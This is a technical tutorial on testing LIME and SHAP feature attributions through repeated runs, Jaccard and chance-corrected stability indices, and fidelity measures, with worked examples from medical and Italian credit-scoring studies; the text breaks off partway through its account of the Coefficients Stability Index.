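# How to test feature-attribution explanations with repeated runs, similarity indices and fidelity measures

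## What feature attributions are and why they need testing

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. In a bank's credit model, for example, the attribution for one applicant might be +0.02 for income, −0.11 for debts and −0.24 for loan amount. The input whose prediction is being explained, here one loan application, is called the instance. Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means a separate method computes them after training without changing the model.

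People want feature attributions because accurate models are often hard to interpret. Even when an engineer can inspect every parameter of a neural network, there are too many to see how the network reached a particular prediction, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). Organisations in lending, health care and public services use attributions to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and demonstrate compliance with regulations. Readers typically get a ranked list of the features that mattered most, according to Hwang, Lee and colleagues in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).

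LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce that list using random sampling, so a second run on the same applicant and the same model can put different features at the top. Even a list that stays the same on every run can misdescribe the model.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Even if a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple model may approximate it well enough near one instance. This simple model, usually linear, is called the surrogate model.

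1. Sample points: generate artificial inputs, 5,000 of them by default in the version for tables.
2. Query the model on each sampled point and record its output.
3. Weight each point by its closeness to the instance. The kernel width, a setting, fixes how fast the weight drops with distance.
4. Select a handful of features, commonly with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero.
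5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with near points counting for more than far ones.
6. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $x$ is the instance, $z$ a sampled point, $\pi_x(z)$ its weight, $f$ the original model and $g$ the surrogate. The surrogate sees a simplified version $z'$ of each point. For a text, $z'$ records which words are present. For a photograph it records which patches are intact and which are grey.

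Sampling is more complicated for tabular data. The standard software divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. For every sampled point, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin, and $z'$ records only whether each value falls in the same bin as the instance's. Each coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "debt between 5,000 and 9,000", rather than to debt in general. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant for credit data that draws each feature from a normal distribution with parameters estimated from the dataset. Both versions draw the features independently, even when they are closely related in real data. Some sampled applicants therefore have combinations of values that could hardly occur in real people, and the surrogate is also fitted to the model's predictions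 for them.

### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. It treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

The rule needs to know what the model would predict if it had only some of the features. Most models cannot take an incomplete row. SHAP software therefore keeps the instance's own values for a subset $S$ of the features, fills in the rest from rows of other people's data (the background data), and averages the model's outputs over those rows. Write $v(S)$ for that average. The Shapley value of feature $i$, out of $d$ features, is

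$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Put the features in a random order and reveal them one at a time: the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average change in the prediction at the moment when feature $i$ arrives, over all possible orders.

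Hwang and colleagues illustrate background data with a loan applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment, with these made-up values:

| Features known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Payment history | 0.70 |
| Savings | 0.50 |
| Loan size | 0.40 |
| Payment history and savings | 0.62 |
| Payment history and loan size | 0.55 |
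| Savings and loan size | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.30 |

Adding payment history raises the prediction by 0.10 if it is added first, by 0.12 after savings alone, by 0.15 after loan size alone, and by 0.05 if it is added last. Weighting these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and summing them gives payment history an attribution of +0.095. The same calculation gives −0.155 for savings and −0.24 for loan size.

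The three numbers add up to −0.30, which is the applicant's prediction (0.30) minus the average prediction (0.60). This property is called completeness, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it together with two other conditions. Absent features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

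The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ depends on the background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features, evaluated at the instance (1, 1). Against a background of (0, 0), each feature gets a Shapley value of one half. Against a background of (1, 0), the second feature gets the full value of 1 because it is the only one that differs from the background. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the prediction relative to different backgrounds, so a user who does not know which background the software used cannot tell which comparison the values describe.

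Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, more than a million for twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but with weights from the Shapley formula. It imposes completeness as a constraint on the fit, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes exact values.

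### Where chance enters

Each LIME run samples new points, so the coefficients vary slightly between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the weights discount distant samples. Visani and colleagues counter that repeated calls under the same conditions may return different explanations, and that a user who makes only one call never notices. Garreau and von Luxburg's theory partly reconciles these views. They proved that the coefficients of tabular LIME converge to fixed values as the number of sampled points grows, but when the kernel width is small, the number of points their guarantee requires rises steeply with the number of features.

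SHAP has two sources of randomness, the choice of background rows and of feature subsets. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, mainly to show that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than older sampling methods for the same accuracy. In everyday use, people run SHAP once. Hwang and colleagues describe a refused loan application for which two SHAP runs shared none of their top three features.

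Training is a third source of variation. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on data in a random order, so two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. If their attributions differ, the cause may be the models rather than the explanation method. It therefore helps to vary two random seeds separately. The explainer seed controls the sampling inside the explanation method while the trained model stays fixed, and the model seed controls training. If someone changes both at once and the attributions disagree, they can't tell whether the explanation method or the training is responsible.

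### Four questions about an explanation

Writers on feature attribution use words such as "reliable" and "robust" in several senses. Four questions need separate answers, because a good answer to one implies very little about the others.

Stability is how similar an explainer's attributions are when it is rerun on the same instance and model with a new seed. A common measure is the Jaccard index of the two runs' top-k sets, where each set holds the k features with the largest attributions regardless of sign. The index is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either.

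An explanation method is robust if it gives nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured robustness by searching the neighbourhood of an instance for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input. LIME and SHAP did well on a linear classifier with two features, but on a small neural network their attributions varied considerably between neighbouring points. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map, which shows which pixels mattered, was very different.

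Low robustness is ambiguous evidence because the model itself may process two neighbouring inputs differently. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the model is likely to use entirely different features, so a correct explanation should also change abruptly. Comparing the two outputs may not reveal this, since different branches can produce the same number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola partly agree. They write that an explanation should probably include the model's quirks if the purpose is to debug the model, but should stick to what the model uses consistently across the neighbourhood if the purpose is to understand the phenomenon behind the data.

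LIME's bins make the ambiguity worse. Two applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. Explanations can also differ considerably for near-identical applicants whom the model treats alike, if a bin boundary separates them.

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and it has no single measure. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models whose workings they knew: logistic regressions and decision trees restricted to at most ten features per instance. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the features that these models used. That is encouraging, but the test works only for models simple enough to understand without LIME. For other models, one measure is the local R-squared, the weighted share of the variation in the model's outputs near the instance that the surrogate reproduces.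 However, Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that it changes with the kernel width. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead perturb the input substantially, predict the change in output from the attributions, and average the squared error of that prediction. The result depends on which perturbations the tester picks, so a statement that an explanation "has high fidelity" means little without the name of the test.

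An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world, and its fidelity is then what makes it useful for finding the error. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

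This problem is harder to spot in the medical case. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated asthmatics faster. A faithful attribution would correctly show that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk, but using it to decide whom to treat first would be dangerous.

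### Stable but wrong, accurate but unstable

Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on a linear model give a clear example of an explanation that is stable but wrong. The right answer can be read directly from such a model. Theirs had ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance lay near the middle. They ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 points per run. With the default four bins, the coefficients matched the theory and reflected the model. With five bins, every coefficient was consistently near zero, wrongly suggesting that no feature mattered.

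For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature equals the model's own coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value in the instance's bin and its average over the other bins. Five equal bins between −10 and 10 have averages of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For an instance in the middle bin, both averages are 0, so LIME gives the feature a coefficient of zero however much weight the model gives it. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the multiplier for an instance in the third bin is about 3.3. In the five-bin case, more samples would only bring repeated runs closer to the wrong value of zero. A fidelity check would reveal the problem, since a surrogate whose coefficients are all near zero is almost constant and has a local R-squared near zero.

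The kernel width can cause similar problems. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed a slightly simplified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* and showed that a poor choice of width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. In later experiments on wine data, they found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied. Two users who chose different widths could therefore each get consistent results from repeated runs with enough samples, yet disagree on whether the feature's influence was positive or negative.

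An estimate can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate on average but unstable from run to run. One way to approximate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features and average the changes. Sarpong and Commey note that this estimator is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Suppose each run in the loan example uses only one order. A run that draws loan size, then payment history, then savings gives −0.20, +0.15 and −0.25, making savings the main reason against the applicant. A run that draws savings, then payment history, then loan size gives −0.10 for savings, +0.12 for payment history and −0.32 for loan size, making loan size the main reason. The top-two sets share one feature out of three, a Jaccard index of 1/3. Averaging over all six orders gives the exact Shapley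 values, but an applicant who receives one letter sees the result of only one run. Both runs' attributions add up to −0.30, so both would pass a check of the total.

Repeated runs can reveal this second failure but not the first, so stability is an unsafe target on its own. A lender could send every refused applicant the same three reasons. That explanation would be perfectly stable and robust, with a Jaccard index of 1 on every comparison, but it would carry no information about anyone's application. Yeh and colleagues make the same point formally, describing the explanation with the least possible sensitivity to its input as a "vacuous constant explanation". Fixing the explainer seed creates a milder version of this problem, because every rerun then returns the same list, however far the first draw was from the exact values.

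Averaging explanations over a neighbourhood is a more legitimate way to make them more stable, but its reported effect on fidelity varies. Yeh and colleagues report that light smoothing improved both sensitivity and fidelity in most of their cases. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. These findings are compatible because light smoothing removes noise, while heavy smoothing eventually produces the same explanation for every input. A stability score doesn't show when smoothing starts to reduce fidelity, so anyone who smooths has to measure fidelity again afterwards.

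## Repeated LIME runs on medical records

Two papers on medical data did much to make the Jaccard index the usual score for repeated LIME runs. Consistency between runs matters in medicine because a doctor who asks twice why a model flagged the same patient expects the same answer.

### Ten runs on one patient

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) used three public datasets covering 699 breast tumour samples, 583 liver patients and 80 hepatitis patients. On each dataset they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. They picked a test patient at random and ran LIME ten times, with 5,000 sampled points per run. They compared the lists of features using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, so identical lists have a distance of zero.

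| Mean Jaccard distance | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.43% | 57.95% |
| Liver disease | 17.87% | 55.00% |
| Hepatitis | 16.46% | 39.04% |

A distance of 58 per cent is an index of 0.42, about the value for two top-five lists that share three features. All six models were more than 90 per cent accurate, so bad models are not the obvious cause of the differences between the lists. But each figure is for a single patient, and the table omits the length of the lists, which affects the index.

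### Averaging over all pairs of runs

For $R$ runs with top-k sets $S_1,\dots,S_R$, the usual score is the mean over all distinct pairs:

$$\bar J=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|S_a\cap S_b|}{|S_a\cup S_b|}$$

Ten runs make 45 pairs and twenty runs make 190. Suppose three runs on one tumour sample return these top-five sets:

- Run 1: area, perimeter, concavity, texture, smoothness
- Run 2: area, perimeter, concavity, texture, radius
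- Run 3: area, perimeter, concavity, radius, symmetry

Runs 1 and 2 share four features, and six features appear in either run, so they score 4/6. Runs 2 and 3 also score 4/6. Runs 1 and 3 share three features out of seven and score 3/7. The mean is 0.59. The index drops faster than the proportion of features shared, so two lists that agree on four features out of five score 0.67 rather than 0.80.

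Software often prints the comparisons as a square grid that includes each run compared with itself. These self-comparisons always show perfect agreement, so averaging the whole grid makes the similarity index too high.

### Twenty runs at five list lengths

In a larger test, reported in *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times per patient and scored the top one, top two and so on up to the top five features. Their method is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel et al.

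Their breast cancer data had 569 samples with 30 features, and the model was a random forest of 500 trees. For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they used the records of 15,309 intensive-care patients and trained a recurrent neural network, a type that processes data in time order. Each patient had 25 measurements for each of 24 hours. LIME treated every measurement at every hour as a separate feature, which made 600 features. These are the mean Jaccard indices for LIME with 1,000 sampled points per run:

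| List length | Breast cancer, one patient | Breast cancer, mean of 50 | Sepsis, patient 1 | Sepsis, patient 2 | Sepsis, mean of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

For the second sepsis patient, a typical pair of runs shared only one or two features out of five. Both sepsis patients scored below the average of the 50, and so did the breast cancer patient for most list lengths. Testing on one patient can therefore give a misleading picture of a model.

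Two aspects of the set-up make LIME look worse here than it might in practice. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 points, a fifth of the software's default of 5,000. And in the sepsis data, temperature at hour 23 in one run and temperature at hour 24 in another count as a mismatch, though a doctor would regard them as nearly the same reason. Summing each measurement's attributions across the hours before ranking them would remove this problem.

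On single breast cancer patients, Zhou and colleagues found top-five indices of 0.59 for a random forest and 0.55 for a neural network, so the gap between these models in Zafar and Khan's results did not reappear either. A support-vector machine, another common type of classifier, scored only 0.18. Stability depends on the particular model and patient, and these few cases do not support a general rule about model types.

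### What the index does not measure

The index does not depend on the order of the features within a list. In the breast cancer patient's results, the score was 0.61 for one feature but 1.00 for two, so LIME always found the same two leading features but sometimes swapped them. The 0.61 corresponds to 15 of the 20 runs putting one feature first and 5 putting the other first, because 105 + 10 = 115 of the 190 pairs of runs would then agree. An explanation that named only the main reason would have changed in one run in four, and the top-two score would not have detected this.

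The signs and sizes of the coefficients do not affect the index. If debt raises the predicted risk in one run and lowers it in the next, the two runs still score 1 if they list the same features. For these cases, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, by Visani and colleagues, provides an index for coefficients. Rank-biased overlap compares ordered lists, with extra weight on the top places. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the average over pairs of runs but replaces the Jaccard index with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two complete rankings.

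List length also changes what a given score means. The breast cancer patient's index for four features was 0.66, but the top three features were the same in every run, so no pair of runs could score below 0.6. An average of 0.66 means that only about 15 per cent of pairs agreed on the fourth feature.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a known formula shows the same effect. The formula had five inputs. Near the test point, two inputs had almost equal influence, so either could rank second, and two others had slopes of 5.2 and 5, so either could rank fourth. LIME's stability scores were similar, at 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four, but it chose the second input fairly consistently and the fourth almost at random. The 0.82 corresponds to a split of 17 runs to 3 over second place, and the 0.79 to a split of 10 to 10 or 11 to 9 over fourth. The top five necessarily scored a perfect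 1.00, because there were only five inputs to list.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Even random lists overlap. Suppose each run picks $k$ of $d$ features completely at random. The number of shared features then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the odds of matching numbers in a lottery:

$$P(m\text{ shared})=\frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{d-k}{k-m}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

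Two such lists have an index of $m/(2k-m)$, and weighting each value by its probability gives the expected score. For top-five lists from ten features:

| Features shared | Probability | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/252 | 0 |
| 1 | 25/252 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 100/252 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 100/252 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 25/252 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 1 |

The index expected by chance is 0.35 with 10 features, 0.10 with 30, 0.03 with 100 and about 0.005 with 600. A score of 0.35 is therefore no better than chance in a model with 10 features, but it indicates substantial agreement in the sepsis network.

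Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of this kind. They required a measure to work for lists of any length, to rise as the selections become less variable, to stay within fixed bounds, to reach its maximum only when all lists are identical, and to have the same expected value for all random selections. The Jaccard index meets every requirement except the last. None of the 15 met all five, so they proposed a new measure:

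$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

Here $\hat p_f$ is the share of runs that list feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average list length. A feature that appears in every run or in none has zero variance, so identical lists score 1. The denominator is the average variance that random lists would have, so random lists score 0 on average. The companion page, *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, gives a few lines of code that compute the measure from a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each run and a column for each feature.

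If every list has the same length, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\Phi=\frac{\bar m-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of features that two runs share and $k^2/d$ is the number that random lists would share. In the three-run example, $\bar m$ is 11/3. The corrected score is 0.47 if the model has 10 features, 0.68 if it has 30 and 0.73 if it has 600, while the Jaccard index is 0.59 in all three cases. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from studies of agreement between human raters, on which a score below 0.40 is poor and a score above 0.75 is excellent. These cut-offs are conventions. They say nothing about how much variation a patient or a doctor should accept.

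Dividing the Jaccard index by its chance value gives a simpler correction, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls lift. Lift can mislead when the number of features varies a lot. With five features listed, the breast cancer patient has a lift of about 6 and the first sepsis patient about 56, although the sepsis lists agreed much less. With only 30 features to choose from, even identical lists of five could not have a lift above about 10.

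With few runs, chance can also shift the estimate. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since one unusual run lowers the similarity of nine of them. In *BIMS-GA*, a 2026 paper on selecting biomarkers for pancreatic cancer, ten runs of the selection method had a mean Jaccard index of 0.804, but ten more runs had 0.521. A chance-corrected index fell from 0.882 to 0.614. That method is not LIME, but the similarities are averaged in the same way, so Zafar and Khan's ten-run figures may be just as imprecise. Nogueira and colleagues provide a confidence interval for their measure, and a tester should report it.

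### More recent results

The medical figures from 2019 and 2021 come from small models and particular settings. Newer tests show that LIME can be much more stable on tables with few features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME five times on each of 120 census records with 12 features, using 5,000 points per run. The model was a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The median overlap between top-three lists was 1.00, and the median rank correlation between runs was 0.944. The attributions still varied slightly between runs, with a median change of 0.44 percentage points in age's share of the total.

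In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, a 2025 conference paper, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested LIME on models that detect attacks on computer networks. They ran each configuration 30 times and compared the top 10 of 32 features. Random lists would score about 0.19 on the similarity index. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the index reached 0.99 for one model when LIME drew its points from a Pareto distribution, but only 0.71 for another model with a normal distribution. They explained only three test instances, so these figures are better evidence that settings matter than that any one setting is best.

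*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that, for models that make predictions from sequences of events, LIME became less stable as the sequences got longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a model built from decision trees. The low scores in the 600-feature sepsis data fit this pattern.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, asked how far down a feature ranking a reader can trust the order. They ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets, estimated the distribution of each feature's score, and found the longest stretch at the top of the ranking in which those distributions were clearly separate. LIME's reliable stretch was never shorter than that of a baseline explainer that gives random scores. With random forests, however,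 it was no longer than the random explainer's on 18 per cent of instances in a dataset on customer churn, 10 per cent in one on diabetes and 20 per cent in one on heart disease.

### DLIME removes the sampling

Zafar and Khan proposed DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, which fits the surrogate to real training records instead of random points.

1. Group the training records by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each record on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.
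2. Stop merging where the gap between successive merges is largest. This left two clusters in all three medical datasets.
3. Find the training record closest to the patient.
4. Fit a linear model to all the records in that record's cluster, and report its coefficients.

The Jaccard distance between ten runs of DLIME was zero for every model. This was guaranteed because DLIME has no randomness, so it always returns the same output for the same input. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, therefore calls for the repeated-run check only when a method is nondeterministic.

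Zafar and Khan measured the stability of DLIME's explanations but not their accuracy, which matters more. With two clusters, DLIME fits every patient's surrogate to one of two sets of records, each too broad to be a close neighbourhood. The hepatitis data had 64 training records after the split, so a cluster held 32 on average, for about 20 features. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of records may affect the accuracy of the explanations. In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for small medical datasets and add real records from a larger, related dataset to the fit. This may improve the neighbourhood, but it requires a suitable second dataset.

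### S-LIME chooses the number of points

Zhou and colleagues kept the random sampling but used an algorithm to set the number of points. LIME selects features one at a time, each time adding the one that correlates most strongly with the part of the model's output that the surrogate does not yet reproduce. If two candidates are nearly tied, a new sample can reverse their order, which may also change later choices.

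Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates, based on $n$ points. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance that a single point contributes to the difference, and $Z_\alpha$ is a threshold from the normal distribution, 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk. The 2 is there because a rerun would have its own sampling error on top of the error in the current run. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many standard errors the difference amounts to, written $Z_p$, and starts again with

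$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

points. If 1,000 points give a difference of 0.8 standard errors, for example, S-LIME asks for 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200 points. For two equally important features the required number has no limit, so the user sets a maximum. Once S-LIME reaches it, the method returns a list without testing.

| List length | Breast cancer, one patient | Breast cancer, mean of 50 | Sepsis, patient 1 | Sepsis, patient 2 | Sepsis, mean of 50 |
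|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

These indices are much higher than LIME's, but S-LIME could use up to 10,000 points for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, against LIME's 1,000. The comparison therefore shows that more sampling helps, but not that S-LIME beats ordinary LIME with the same number of points. S-LIME's advantage is that it determines when to stop sampling. Its guarantee is looser than it may appear, because each step compares only the two leading candidates, and five steps with a 5 per cent risk each can add up to a 25 per cent risk that some choice would change.

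Sampling more points also doesn't fix errors that sampling did not cause. S-LIME would converge on the same zero coefficients that Garreau and von Luxburg found with five bins, if it ever met the test for ending sampling.

### GLIME changes where the points fall

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of LIME's instability on images to the weights it gives its samples. LIME switches off each patch of a photograph with probability one half, so a typical sample is missing half of them. In their analysis, a sample with $r$ missing patches gets the weight $e^{-r/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. For a picture with 20 patches, a sample missing ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even one missing patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one missing. Almost none of the samples therefore affect the fit.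 The regularisation term, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, dominates, and small random differences in sampling decide the ranking.

GLIME draws points near the instance more often and weights all sampled points equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds LIME's weights into the sampling probabilities and converges to the same explanation as LIME. Another, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the instance, which changes the neighbourhood and therefore the explanation.

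Tan and colleagues tested LIME and GLIME on 100 photographs with ten seeds each and compared the top 20 patches. With the default width, LIME had a similarity index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400. The researchers also proved upper bounds on the number of samples needed, which grow polynomially with the number of patches for GLIME-Binomial and exponentially for LIME. Because these are upper bounds, LIME may need fewer samples in practice.

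Under the published formula, GLIME-Binomial at the default width keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-16})$, so it removes about one patch in nine million. A run of 400 samples would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the intact photograph. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly because they contained no information about any patch. This is hard to reconcile with the better surrogate fit that Tan and colleagues report for GLIME, and it gives users a good reason to check how many samples have missing patches before they trust a high index.

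### What a fixed seed achieves

The simplest way to get identical explanations is to fix the explainer seed. An auditor can then regenerate the explanation that a patient received, and a programmer can tell whether a software change altered the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, calls reproducibility a regulatory and ethical requirement for high-stakes clinical decisions, and a fixed seed would satisfy that requirement in the literal sense.

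The choice of seed is still arbitrary. For Zhou and colleagues' breast cancer patient, about three quarters of runs ranked one feature first and a quarter ranked another first. A hospital that fixed the seed would show every doctor the same main reason, but that reason would depend on the seed chosen. Someone could also try several seeds and keep the explanation they preferred. Recording the seed before generating any explanations prevents this, but does not make the recorded seed better than the others.

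Fixed seeds also inflate the agreement between explanations in some comparisons. Patel changed how the model received a person's age and compared explanations before and after, using the same LIME seed for both. The median rank correlation was at least 0.986, whereas two runs with different seeds and no change to the input correlated at only 0.944. Sharing a seed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a change, because both explanations then contain the same sampling noise, but the resulting agreement does not measure stability.

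Setting the seed once at the start of a program also makes each patient's explanation depend on how many patients were processed before. Patel avoided this by deriving a separate seed from the instance and the repeat number, so each explanation could be reproduced on its own. A clinical system can do the same, storing one seed per patient for the record and using other seeds to measure stability. If the reasons change with the seed, averaging the coefficients over many runs or sampling more points reduces the dependence on any single seed.

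## Stability indices for an Italian credit-scoring model

Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices for LIME. One covers the features it selects, and the other covers those features' coefficients, which the Jaccard index doesn't measure. They tested both indices on a model that predicts whether Italian borrowers will repay.

### The loan data

Visani and colleagues used an anonymised sample of 56,311 loan applications from several Italian financial institutions, with about 3 per cent bad payers. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, on 39,418 of the applications. On the other 16,893, the model scored over 3 points higher than logistic regression on the Gini index, a standard measure of how well a credit model separates good payers from bad.

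Before training, they cut the data to the 20 most important features, partly to help LIME work. When they applied LIME to a model with 100 features, almost all the features got similar, small coefficients. With so many features, the sampled points all lie about equally far from the applicant, so the weights no longer separate near points from distant ones. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features can't assume that LIME will be as stable as it was with these 20.

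### The Variables Stability Index

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common. For $R$ runs that each list $k$ features,

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|S_a\cap S_b|}{k}$$

Suppose three runs each list seven features for the same applicant. Runs 1 and 2 share six features, runs 2 and 3 share six, and runs 1 and 3 share five. The VSI is (6/7 + 6/7 + 5/7)/3, or 81 per cent. The average Jaccard index for the same pairs is 69 per cent, because it divides by the number of distinct features across the two lists rather than by seven.

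| Features shared, out of 7 | VSI | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.27 |
| Random lists from 20 features, on average | 35% | 0.22 |

The VSI is easier to read, but random lists score 35 per cent on average, because each feature in one list has a 7 in 20 chance of appearing in another. When all lists have the same length $k$ and the model has $d$ features, subtracting $k/d$ from the VSI and dividing by $1-k/d$ gives exactly the chance-corrected measure of Nogueira and colleagues.

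### The Coefficients Stability Index

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether a feature's coefficients in different runs are close enough to count as equal. LIME fits its surrogate by weighted ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ that pulls coefficients towards zero. The calculation has five steps.

1. For each run, estimate the size of the surrogate's errors. This estimate, $\hat\sigma^2$, is the weighted sum of squared errors divided by $n-k$, where $n$ is the number of sampled points.
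2. Calculate the variance of each coefficient from the matrix
$$\hat\sigma^2\,(X^\top WX+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top WX\,(X^\top WX+\lambda I)^{-1}$$
where $X$ has one row per sampled point and $W$ holds the points' weights.
3. Put a 95 per cent interval around each coefficient, reaching 1.96 standard errors to either side.
4. For each feature, take every pair of runs that selected it and find the share of pairs whose intervals overlap.
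5. Average these shares over the features.

Visani and colleagues considered a standard test for equal coefficients but rejected it. The ridge penalty shrinks a coefficient by an amount that depends on the sampled points, so the expected values differ slightly between runs.

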